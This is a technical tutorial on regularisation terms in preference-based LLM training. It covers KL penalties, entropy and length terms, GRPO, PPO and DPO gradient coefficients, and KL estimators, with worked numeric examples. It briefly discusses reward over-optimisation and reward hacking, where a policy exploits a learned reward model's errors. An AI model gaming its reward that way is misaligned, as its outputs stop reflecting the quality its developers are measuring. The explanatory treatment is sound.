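# Choosing the regularisation term in preference-based policy optimisation: divergence from a reference model, entropy and length penalties

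## Where a regularisation term enters the training update

Preference-based policy optimisation methods adjust a language model towards responses that people, or another model acting as judge, prefer. They are used late in training, once the model can already predict text and follow instructions. Developers score the model's responses and change its parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Too much of this training ruins the model, and Lambert (2026) lists some symptoms in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer.

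Developers add a regularisation term to the training objective to restrain the optimisation. The term may be a penalty for moving away from a reference model (usually the model that training started from), a bonus for keeping the choice of words random, or a penalty for long answers. All three change the same multiplier on each training step.

### From preferences to rewards

The raw material is usually a preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a judgement about which response is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such judgements into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring response 1 to response 2 is

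P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any difference in scores to a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point of such a reward is arbitrary.

To build a reward model, developers attach a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single score, then train it to minimise −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over many pairs of responses. The trained model gives a reward r(x, y) for any prompt x and response y, including responses nobody has judged. It can score those responses wrongly, and optimising against it will favour responses that it scores too highly. Reward over-optimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to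 measure falls.

Mathematics and programming tasks can instead use a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as whether the final answer matches or the code passes a test. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe how the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, kept learned reward models out of its early reinforcement learning for fear of reward hacking, and added them only in the final stage. A major reason to stay near a reference model is that a learned reward model becomes unreliable far away from it. An answer checker has gaps of its own, since a right answer can follow from bad reasoning, but it doesn't degrade in the same way, so a penalty that helps with one kind of reward may be useless with the other.

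### The policy gradient

The policy π is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over complete responses to a prompt. The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The reference model π_ref is the same kind of distribution.

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses:

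| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 100 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 200 |

The reference model's responses have an average reward of 0.5 and an average length of 80 tokens. The response with the highest reward is also the rarest and the longest.

Plain reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest average reward, J = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y), summed over responses y. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that a quantity rises fastest. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

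∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x).

The right-hand side, called the policy gradient, is an average over the policy's own responses. A trainer can therefore estimate it by sampling some responses, scoring them, multiplying each one's ∇log π by its reward, and averaging the results. This doesn't require differentiating the reward, which would be impossible for a pass-or-fail test.

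The gradient estimate is noisy, and the reward's arbitrary zero point makes it worse. If every reward happens to be positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response. Subtracting a baseline b that does not depend on the response leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and the baseline therefore contributes Σ π b ∇log π = b ∇Σ π = b ∇1 = 0. A well-chosen baseline also reduces the noise. Reward minus baseline is called the advantage. With the reference model's average reward of 0.5 as the baseline, the advantages are −0.5 for A, +0.5 for B and +1.5 for C.

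If the policy is a softmax with one adjustable score per response, the gradient for each score is the response's probability times its advantage: −0.30 for A, +0.15 for B and +0.15 for C. The scores for B and C therefore rise at the same rate at first. Once the average reward passes B's reward of 1, B's advantage turns negative and training begins to suppress it. Training ends with all the probability on C, an average reward of 2 and a length of 200 tokens every time.

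Without a regulariser, the optimal policy always outputs C, whatever the reference probabilities were. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), avoiding this degenerate optimum requires a penalty for diverging from the reference. However, an entropy bonus would also keep some probability on other responses. If the reward model scored C too highly by mistake, the unregularised policy still outputs C on every attempt.

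### The gradient coefficient

Most training methods in this field differ less than their names suggest. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, wrote the update for all the common ones in a single form:

∇J = average over (x, y) from D of (1/|y|) Σ GC(x, y, t) ∇log π(y_t)

The sum runs over the |y| tokens of the response, and π(y_t) is the probability of token t given everything before it. Dividing by |y| has side effects on response length. A method must specify the data source D, the reward function, and the rule that turns a reward into the gradient coefficient, GC. The coefficient's sign determines whether training raises or lowers a token's probability, and its size determines how strongly.

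| Method | Data source | Gradient coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chosen demonstrations | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Samples from the starting model | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Plain reward maximisation | Samples from the current policy | Advantage |
| PPO | Samples from a recent policy | Advantage times a probability ratio, or 0 after clipping |
| GRPO | Groups of samples from a recent policy | Group-relative advantage plus a KL term |
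| DPO | Fixed preference pairs | Positive for the preferred response, equally negative for the rejected one |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate sample answers, cannot discourage anything because it gives every token of every demonstration a coefficient of 1. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward still to come at each token and uses this prediction as a baseline, so the coefficient varies within a response. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no second network. It samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For responses A, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the advantages are −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage.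 Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on existing preference pairs without a separate reward model, and its coefficients shrink as the policy comes to favour the preferred response more strongly than the reference model does.

Shao and colleagues tested some of these choices on a 1.3-billion-parameter mathematics model. They compared two versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that used the same coefficient and differed only in whether the samples came from the starting model or the current policy. The version that sampled from the current policy did clearly better late in training, which is good evidence that the data source matters by itself. GRPO outperformed both. Shao and colleagues attribute this to its coefficients, which vary in size and sign, but GRPO also took its scores from a learned reward model while the other two used an answer check, so the comparison doesn't isolate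 the coefficient's effect.

### KL divergence and entropy

The usual measure of distance from a reference model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is based on the log-ratio log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The log-ratio is zero where the two models give a response the same probability, positive where the policy makes it more probable, and negative where the policy makes it less probable. Averaging the log-ratio over the policy's own samples gives the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref). The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), inverts the ratio and averages over the reference model's samples. Entropy, which doesn't depend on the reference model, is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's samples. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and largest for one that spreads its probability evenly.

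If a reference model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, its entropy is 0.50 (in natural logarithms). A policy that gives each answer with equal probability has a reverse KL of 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) = 0.22 and an entropy of 0.69. A policy that always answers "yes" has a reverse KL of log(1/0.8), which is also 0.22, and an entropy of zero. A reverse-KL penalty is therefore exactly the same for both policies, while an entropy bonus is at its maximum for the first and zero for the second.

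The direction of the KL also affects when the penalty becomes infinite. Forward KL is infinite for the policy that always answers "yes", because the reference model sometimes gives a different answer. Reverse KL is infinite when the policy gives an answer that has zero probability under the reference model. Wang and colleagues point to this property of reverse KL as a safeguard against degenerate text, which has almost no probability under a reference model.

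### In the reward, in the loss, or inside the comparison

The oldest of the three arrangements for language models puts the penalty in the reward. The trainer replaces r(x, y) with

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where β sets the penalty's weight. Averaged over the policy's samples, this is the expected reward minus β times the reverse KL. The policy now appears inside the reward as well, so the derivative gains a term, but that term averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline does. What remains is a gradient coefficient of reward minus β times log-ratio, less any baseline.

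The penalty can change the coefficient's sign. Suppose training has brought the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and β is 0.5. Without the penalty, the average reward is 1.7, so the coefficient is +0.3 for C and −0.7 for B. With the penalty, C's reward drops from 2 to 0.96, because the policy now produces C eight times as often as the reference model does, and B's reward rises from 1 to 1.55. The average is now 1.01, so the coefficient becomes −0.05 for C and +0.54 for B, and training moves probability back from C to B.

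Other terms can also enter through the reward. A length penalty of 0.01 per token would reduce the rewards of both B and C to zero and remove C's lead over B. When developers apply PPO to language models, they usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward at each token, so the penalty passes through the baseline and the advantage before it reaches the coefficient.

The original form of GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead of the reward. The advantage then reflects only the reward, and each token's coefficient gains a second term, β(π_ref(y_t)/π(y_t) − 1). This term is −0.5β for a token that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and +β for a token that is half as probable. Shao and colleagues used β = 0.04 with a learned reward on mathematics questions, so the corrections in these two cases are −0.02 and +0.04, which are small compared with advantages that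 are often near 1. An entropy bonus can also be added to the loss as a separate term. The choice between reward and loss matters because it can change the gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that a sample estimate of the KL can be correct on average and still produce a gradient that is wrong on average.

DPO has no explicit reward from which to subtract a penalty, so the reference model enters through the preference loss. Each response's implicit reward, β times its log-ratio, replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. The gradient coefficient is β σ(implicit reward of the rejected response − implicit reward of the preferred one), with a plus sign for the preferred response and a minus sign for the rejected one. Since σ is never negative, the reference model can shrink a response's coefficient but cannot reverse its sign. In the penalised-reward example, by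 contrast, the highest-scoring response had a negative coefficient.

### Clipping limits the step, not the distance

PPO also restrains the policy with a clip, which is easy to confuse with a KL penalty. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the policy no longer matches π_old, the version that produced the batch. PPO corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each advantage by the ratio ρ = π(y_t)/π_old(y_t). Schulman et al. introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) with a clip that removes the incentive to move ρ outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. A common value of ε is 0.2.

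For the coefficient, clipping is all or nothing. When the advantage is positive and ρ already exceeds 1 + ε, the coefficient is zero. When the advantage is negative and ρ has already fallen below 1 − ε, it is zero again. Everywhere else it is simply ρ times the advantage. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) accordingly treats clipping as a mask that switches the gradient off. (Its "reference policy" is a probability in the denominator of the update, and has nothing to do with the reference model of a KL penalty.)

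If the trainer takes only one step per batch, as is common with language models, ρ equals 1 and the clip never acts. Lambert observes that the KL penalty is then the restraint that matters. In practice ρ is rarely exactly 1 because, as Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities. They also argue that the ratio is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. A token that goes from a probability of 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100 but has hardly changed the policy, while one that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has shifted almost a fifth of the probability, yet its ratio of 0.81 is inside the usual clip. Their alternative scales the coefficient by the size of the probability shift. Although the paper's title refers to divergence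 regularisation, this shift is measured from the policy that generated the data, not from a fixed reference.

The main difference between the clip and the divergence penalty is that the penalty uses a fixed reference. π_old is updated with every new batch, while π_ref stays the same. If response C is a single token with a probability of 0.1, and each batch raises that probability by the full 20 per cent that the clip allows, it reaches 0.62 after ten batches without any update exceeding the limit. The clip slows the policy's shift towards C but does not prevent it.

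## The KL penalty and the policy it aims for

A KL penalty determines the policy that training aims for, whereas clipping only limits how far one batch can move the policy. The best policy under a KL-penalised objective has an exact formula that depends only on the reference model, the rewards and the penalty coefficient β.

### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt x, the trainer maximises the average reward minus β times the reverse KL. As a single sum over responses, the objective is

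J(π) = Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

Setting β to zero gives back plain reward maximisation. For any positive β, replace r with β log exp(r/β), which is the same number, and merge the two logarithms:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the denominator added up to one over all responses. It doesn't, so divide it by its total, Z = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). The result is a probability distribution,

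π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, adds the condition that rewards have an upper limit, since otherwise Z could be infinite. The last identity, which also appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), implies that every other policy falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from π*, so maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising that divergence.

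In the three-response example, with β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) gives 0.6 for A, 0.3e = 0.82 for B and 0.1e² = 0.74 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the third row below.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 98 |
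| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 162 |
| Near zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.30 | 200 |

The average length doubles between the first row and the fourth because the optimum favours C, which happens to be long. Neither the reward nor the penalty includes a length term.

Adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator of π* and Z by the same factor, which leaves π* unchanged. The arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward therefore doesn't affect the optimal policy. The scale of the rewards does. As *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* points out, the optimum depends on the reward and β only through their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

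### The coefficient as a restoring force

Differentiating J takes some care because the policy appears twice in each term of the sum, once as the weight π(y|x) and once inside the logarithm. By the product rule, each term contributes ∇π times the bracket, plus π times the gradient of the bracket. The bracket's gradient is −β∇log π, and π∇log π = ∇π, so

∇J = Σ [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β] ∇π(y|x).

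The extra −β is the same for every response, so it cancels just as a baseline does: −β Σ ∇π = 0. Substituting π∇log π for ∇π in what remains gives an average over the policy's own samples:

∇J = Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] ∇log π(y|x).

The term in brackets is the exact gradient coefficient, and Wang and colleagues base their whole classification of training methods on it. Estimating it from a limited number of samples is a separate problem, and several incorrect methods are in common use.

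Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, call the log-ratio "a linear restoring force in log-probability". At β = 0.5, each doubling of a response's probability relative to the reference model subtracts about 0.35 from its coefficient, and each halving adds the same amount. A response that has become eight times as likely therefore loses 1.04. Training settles when r − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response, because subtracting the baseline then leaves every coefficient at zero. At β = 0.5, that common value is 1.06 for A, B and C. C has the highest reward, but its coefficient was negative once its probability reached 0.8 because that is above the 0.66 at which it settles.

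The KL penalty on a response grows slowly, adding the same 0.35 for each doubling of the response's probability when β = 0.5. The odds of the better response therefore have to rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, before the penalty offsets a reward lead of 2. In general, a lead of Δ multiplies the odds by exp(Δ/β), which grows very fast as β shrinks.

### The entropy bonus inside the penalty

Splitting the logarithm of the ratio separates the penalty into two familiar quantities:

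−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ π(y|x) log π_ref(y|x).

H(π) is the policy's entropy, so the penalty already contains an entropy bonus with weight β. The remaining sum, with its sign reversed, is the cross-entropy from the policy to the reference model, which is low when the policy gives responses that the reference model would often produce.

Splitting reverse KL into cross-entropy minus entropy explains why, in the earlier yes-or-no example, a random policy and one that always answered "yes" had the same reverse KL of 0.22. The random policy has a cross-entropy of 0.92, from which its entropy of 0.69 is subtracted. The policy that always answers "yes" has a cross-entropy of only 0.22, but its entropy is zero, so nothing is subtracted.

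Removing either half of the KL penalty changes the optimum a great deal. Without the entropy, each response has a fixed score of r + β log π_ref, and the best policy always gives the response with the highest score. At β = 1 the scores are −0.51 for A, −0.20 for B and −0.30 for C, so it would always answer B. Without the cross-entropy, the reference model drops out and the optimum is proportional to exp(r/β), which gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Over all possible strings of tokens, this optimum would make gibberish as likely as good prose wherever the reward model scored them equally. The problem doesn't show up in this example because all three responses are sensible.

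### Origins of the penalty

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) implements both the full KL penalty and a version without the entropy term. The aim was to train a recurrent neural network that composed melodies to follow rules of music theory without losing what it had learned from real tunes. A frozen copy of the network served as the reference. The simplest method added the copy's log-probability for each note to the reward, which leads to a deterministic policy. Also subtracting the trained network's own log-probability turned the sum into a KL penalty and made the optimal policy random again. This approach came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller is penalised for departing from some default behaviour. The rewards were based on music rules and, in a second application, measures of how drug-like a molecule was, rather than on human preferences.

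Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the same penalty when fine-tuning the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 language model against a reward model trained on human comparisons. They gave three reasons: the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and, in tasks where people judged only style, it had to keep the text coherent and on topic. In those tasks, the penalty was part of the task definition.

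They also checked how close training came to π*, using a smaller model and a known reward, the output of a sentiment classifier. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, the policy's reward was well below the optimum at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. Their summarisation runs used β = 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, with rewards scaled to a variance of one under the reference model. Under the optimal policy, a reward advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a response's odds by 22,000 at β = 0.1 and by about 300 trillion at 0.03, so the optimal policy can lie very far from the reference.

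*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept the penalised reward, along with the first two reasons for it, for models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, extended the method from summaries to general instructions and gave over-optimisation of the reward model as the reason for the penalty. Performance still fell on public language benchmarks, and the developers added a term that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text. A KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on the policy's own responses to the training prompts, so it does not directly protect its behaviour on other text. It is still the most popular regulariser in work on human feedback as of 2026, according to Lambert.

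### One penalty for each token

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so trainers can apply the penalty token by token. In the usual PPO setup, described in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), each token receives −β log(π(y_t)/π_ref(y_t)), and the last token also receives the reward model's score for the whole response.

A token's coefficient includes only the rewards and penalties that fall on that token or later ones, because the choice of a token cannot affect what came before it. Suppose that β = 0.5 and that the policy is eight times as likely as the reference model to produce response C, which has a reward of 2. Suppose also that the change comes from two of the response's 200 tokens, one that is now twice as probable and a later one that is four times as probable. Their penalties are 0.35 and 0.69. Before any baseline, the coefficient for every token up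 to and including the first of these is 2 − 1.04 = 0.96, the same as for the whole sequence. It is 1.31 for the tokens after that, up to and including the second, and 2 for the rest.

The penalty is a sum over tokens, so longer responses can accumulate a larger penalty. A log-ratio of 0.01 at every token adds up to 0.5 over 50 tokens and to 2 over 200.

### What the optimum preserves

Dividing π* for one response by π* for another cancels Z and leaves the odds:

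π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

If the reference model gives a response a probability of zero, no finite reward can raise it. Language models almost never assign an exact zero, so in practice the formula rules nothing out. The optimum can still put nearly all its probability on one response. At β = 0.1 in the three-response example, it gives C a probability of 0.9999, though A and B remain possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the optimum cannot collapse when every option has some probability under the reference. This is true only if "collapse" means that an option's probability falls to exactly zero.

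Two responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. This matters most for verifiable rewards, where every correct answer typically earns the same reward. If a checker accepted B and C and rejected A, every mixture of B and C, including B alone, would maximise reward without a KL penalty. With the penalty, B stays three times as likely as C. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, which is the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) found that GRPO with any positive β kept both of two separate groups of rewarded actions in a toy problem with 100 actions.

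The KL penalty can preserve the reference model's variety but cannot add to it. If two correct solutions earn the same reward and the reference model makes one a thousand times more likely than the other, the optimal policy does too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues on these grounds that common settings, such as a small β with equal verifiable rewards, make the optimal policy concentrate on a few outputs, so a policy that loses its variety may be optimising the objective correctly.

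Keeping the reference model's variety limits performance more when that model is weak. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested this with a half-billion-parameter model and automatically checked answers. On the PantryPlan task, training with β = 0.3 produced a diversity score of 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and the model solved 82.5 per cent of problems within eight attempts. On the MathIR task, the same β produced a diversity score of only 0.10 and a success rate of 21 per cent, while another method, which retrained on stored correct solutions, reached 82 per cent. The odds formula may explain the low success rate. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, β = 0.3 allows the odds of a correct answer to rise at most 28-fold at the optimum, so a model that starts with one correct answer in a hundred attempts could reach at most 22 in a hundred.

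This assumes that the network can represent π*, but Dymetman argues that real networks usually cannot. The best available policy is then the one with the highest score among those the network can represent, and when β is small, that score depends almost entirely on the share of correct answers. In one of his examples, one policy gives 93 per cent correct answers and almost matches the filtered reference model, while another gives 98 per cent but puts most of its probability on a single correct answer. When β is below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher.

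### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the results to add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior, the updated belief about which response to give.

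The analogy becomes exact if every reward is zero or less, which subtracting a constant can arrange. Then exp(r/β) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that a response counts as acceptable. In the running example, subtracting 2 from each reward and setting β = 1 gives acceptance probabilities of 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B and 1 for C. Drawing responses from the reference model and keeping them at those rates yields A, B and C in the proportions 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which matches π* without any training. About 29 per cent of the samples are kept at β = 1 and 15 per cent at β = 0.5. With long responses and the small values of β used in practice, almost no samples would be kept, which is a good reason to train a model instead. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) nevertheless builds on the equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

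Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that the penalty would be needed even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Maximising the reward alone would make the model produce only its single best response, which few people want from a language model. They also suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework, since methods that match a target distribution without it also work well. That seems too strong, because J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*) makes penalised reward maximisation and matching π* the same optimisation, with the same gradients.

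More usefully, they distinguish training that fails to reach π* from a π* that is itself a bad target. A better optimiser won't help with the second problem. If the reward model overrates C, even perfect optimisation at β = 0.5 produces C two times out of three.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. They also do not explain why, in earlier experiments with human feedback, the average reward during training rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the formula for π* does give a square-root curve, with a gain in average reward of s√(2 KL) at the optimum. But each point on that curve is the optimum for a different value of β, whereas the experiments followed single training runs that had not yet reached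 any optimum.

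## Estimating the KL penalty from samples: in the reward or in the loss

Trainers can't compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because the sum runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. Trainers instead estimate the divergence from the few responses the policy generates for each prompt. Developers have often chosen an estimator for how accurately it measures the KL, but training only uses the gradient, and an accurate estimator can produce a gradient that weakens, removes or partly reverses the penalty.

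### Three estimators of one divergence

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, described the estimators that most training software now uses. For a response y sampled from the policy, let δ = π_ref(y)/π(y). Then

k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½ (log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ.

The first, k1, is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref). The earlier yes-or-no example shows how the three estimators behave. The reference model answers "yes" with probability 0.8, the policy gives each answer with probability 0.5, and the true reverse KL is 0.22.

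| Estimator | If the sample is "yes" | If the sample is "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.47 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| k2 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| k3 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

k1 is unbiased (right on average), but single samples are far off, and half of them are negative even though a KL divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* identifies both problems in practice. k2 is less noisy and never negative, but it is slightly biased. k3 seems to combine the advantages of both. It adds δ − 1 to k1, and this term averages to zero because the average of δ over the policy's samples is Σ π (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1. The added term also cancels much of the noise, and because log δ never exceeds δ − 1, the result is never negative. Shao and colleagues chose k3 for GRPO, noting that it is unbiased and always positive.

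k3's low noise depends on the two distributions being close. Liu and colleagues sampled from a narrow bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and estimated its KL from a standard one. The true value was 1.13. In four runs of 10,000 samples each, the standard deviation of k1 stayed near 0.67, while that of k3 ranged from 1.5 to 27 and its average fell as low as 0.66. The noise comes from outcomes that the reference often produces and the sampled distribution almost never does, where δ is enormous. Training tends to narrow a policy, so language models can run into the same problem.

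### Half of the gradient goes missing

The average of an estimator k over the policy's samples is Σ π(y) k(y). As in the penalised objective, the policy appears twice, here as the weight π(y) and inside k, so the product rule gives

∇ Σ π(y) k(y) = average over the policy's samples of [k ∇log π + ∇k].

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use this split to show what goes wrong in common training code. When the estimate is in the reward, the trainer treats k as a fixed number and computes only the k ∇log π part. When it is in the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the ∇k part, because it treats the sampled tokens as fixed data and so omits how the parameters affect which tokens are sampled.

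Either half of the gradient can be enough, depending on the estimator. The correct coefficient for the reverse KL is log(π/π_ref), which the trainer multiplies by β and subtracts from the reward's coefficient. Putting k1 in the reward gives exactly this coefficient, because k1 = log(π/π_ref). The omitted half, ∇k1 = ∇log π, averages to zero, as a baseline's contribution does.

For the loss, the coefficient is the derivative of k with respect to log π. Raising log π by a small amount raises −log δ by the same amount and lowers δ by that amount times δ. The derivatives are therefore

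- k1 as a loss: 1
- k2 as a loss: −log δ = log(π/π_ref)
- k3 as a loss: 1 − δ = 1 − π_ref/π.

k2 has the wrong average value and the right gradient. k1 has the right average value and, as a loss, no useful gradient at all. Its coefficient is 1 for every response, so the reference model has dropped out and the update averages to zero. Liu and colleagues present the match between k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss as a new result, though Tang and Munos had derived k2's correct gradient a few months earlier.

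k3 as a loss, GRPO's choice, does restrain the policy, but with a different divergence. The 1 averages to zero, and what remains is −Σ π_ref ∇log π, the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse".) Some methods use forward KL deliberately, but in GRPO it is a by-product of differentiating k3.

k3 is worse in the reward. Its coefficient is log(π/π_ref) + δ − 1, and the extra δ adds the forward-KL gradient with its sign reversed. Minimising this penalty therefore pushes the reverse KL down but the forward KL up.

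Two tokens show how far apart the coefficients can be. One is 90 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and the other is one-fiftieth as probable. A positive coefficient pushes the token's probability down.

| Estimator and placement | π = 0.9, π_ref = 0.01 | π = 0.01, π_ref = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 as a loss | 4.50 | −3.9 |
| k3 as a loss | 0.99 | −49 |
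| k1 as a loss | 1 | 1 |
| k3 in the reward | 3.51 | 45 |

With k3 as a loss, the coefficient cannot exceed 1, however far the policy has raised a token's probability. At GRPO's original β of 0.04, the penalty can therefore lower a token's total coefficient by at most 0.04. Liu and colleagues expect this limit to weaken the penalty late in training, when the policy has greatly raised the probability of some responses.

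For the suppressed token, the same β gives an upward push of 1.96, which is larger than most advantages. The policy samples this token only once in a hundred draws, so the average push is 0.49β, compared with 0.04β for the correct gradient. The push towards the reference is therefore about 12 times too strong on average, and it comes in rare, large updates.

With k3 in the reward, the penalty has the wrong sign for the suppressed token. The trainer subtracts 45β from the reward for a token that is already too rare, which makes the token rarer still and increases its next penalty.

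Tang and Munos argue that k3's restraining effect is an accident. Multiplying its added term, δ − 1, by any number m gives log(π/π_ref) + m(δ − 1), whose average is still exactly the reverse KL because δ − 1 averages to zero. But when this estimator is used as a loss, its average gradient is m times the forward-KL gradient. Setting m to 0 therefore gives no penalty, 1 gives GRPO's penalty, 2 doubles it, and −1 drives the policy away from the reference model.

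GRPO's version also aims for a different policy. For a single choice between complete responses, the forward-KL optimum is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-response example with β = 1, this gives 0.27 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.48 for C, whereas the reverse-KL optimum is 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The highest-scoring response gains at the expense of the middle one, even though β and the rewards are the same.

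### Effects on later tokens and on β

These coefficients treat a response as a single choice, but training software usually applies the loss separately to each token. A token's loss then includes only that token's log-ratio, whereas a penalty in the reward would also count the log-ratios of later tokens.

In the earlier example of a 200-token response, the reward was 2, β was 0.5, and one token had become twice as probable and a later one four times as probable. With the penalty in the reward, every token up to and including the first changed one has a coefficient of 0.96. With k2 as a token-level loss, the first changed token has a coefficient of 1.65 and the unchanged tokens before it have 2. The token-level loss therefore doesn't discourage an ordinary opening word whose own probability hasn't changed, even if that word leads the policy into text that the reference model would almost never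 write.

The equivalence between k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss therefore does not hold for token-level losses, and Liu and colleagues state that their derivation treats the whole response as one action. According to Tang and Munos, the token-level k3 loss averages forward KLs over contexts sampled from the policy, whereas a true forward KL would use contexts sampled from the reference model. The gradient of this loss is therefore neither the gradient of any standard divergence between complete responses nor a part of such a gradient.

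The penalty's placement also interacts with GRPO's normalisation. Shao and colleagues put the penalty in the loss to avoid complicating the advantage. This is a reasonable concern because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the penalty is in the reward and every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales these differences up to about 1, whatever β is.

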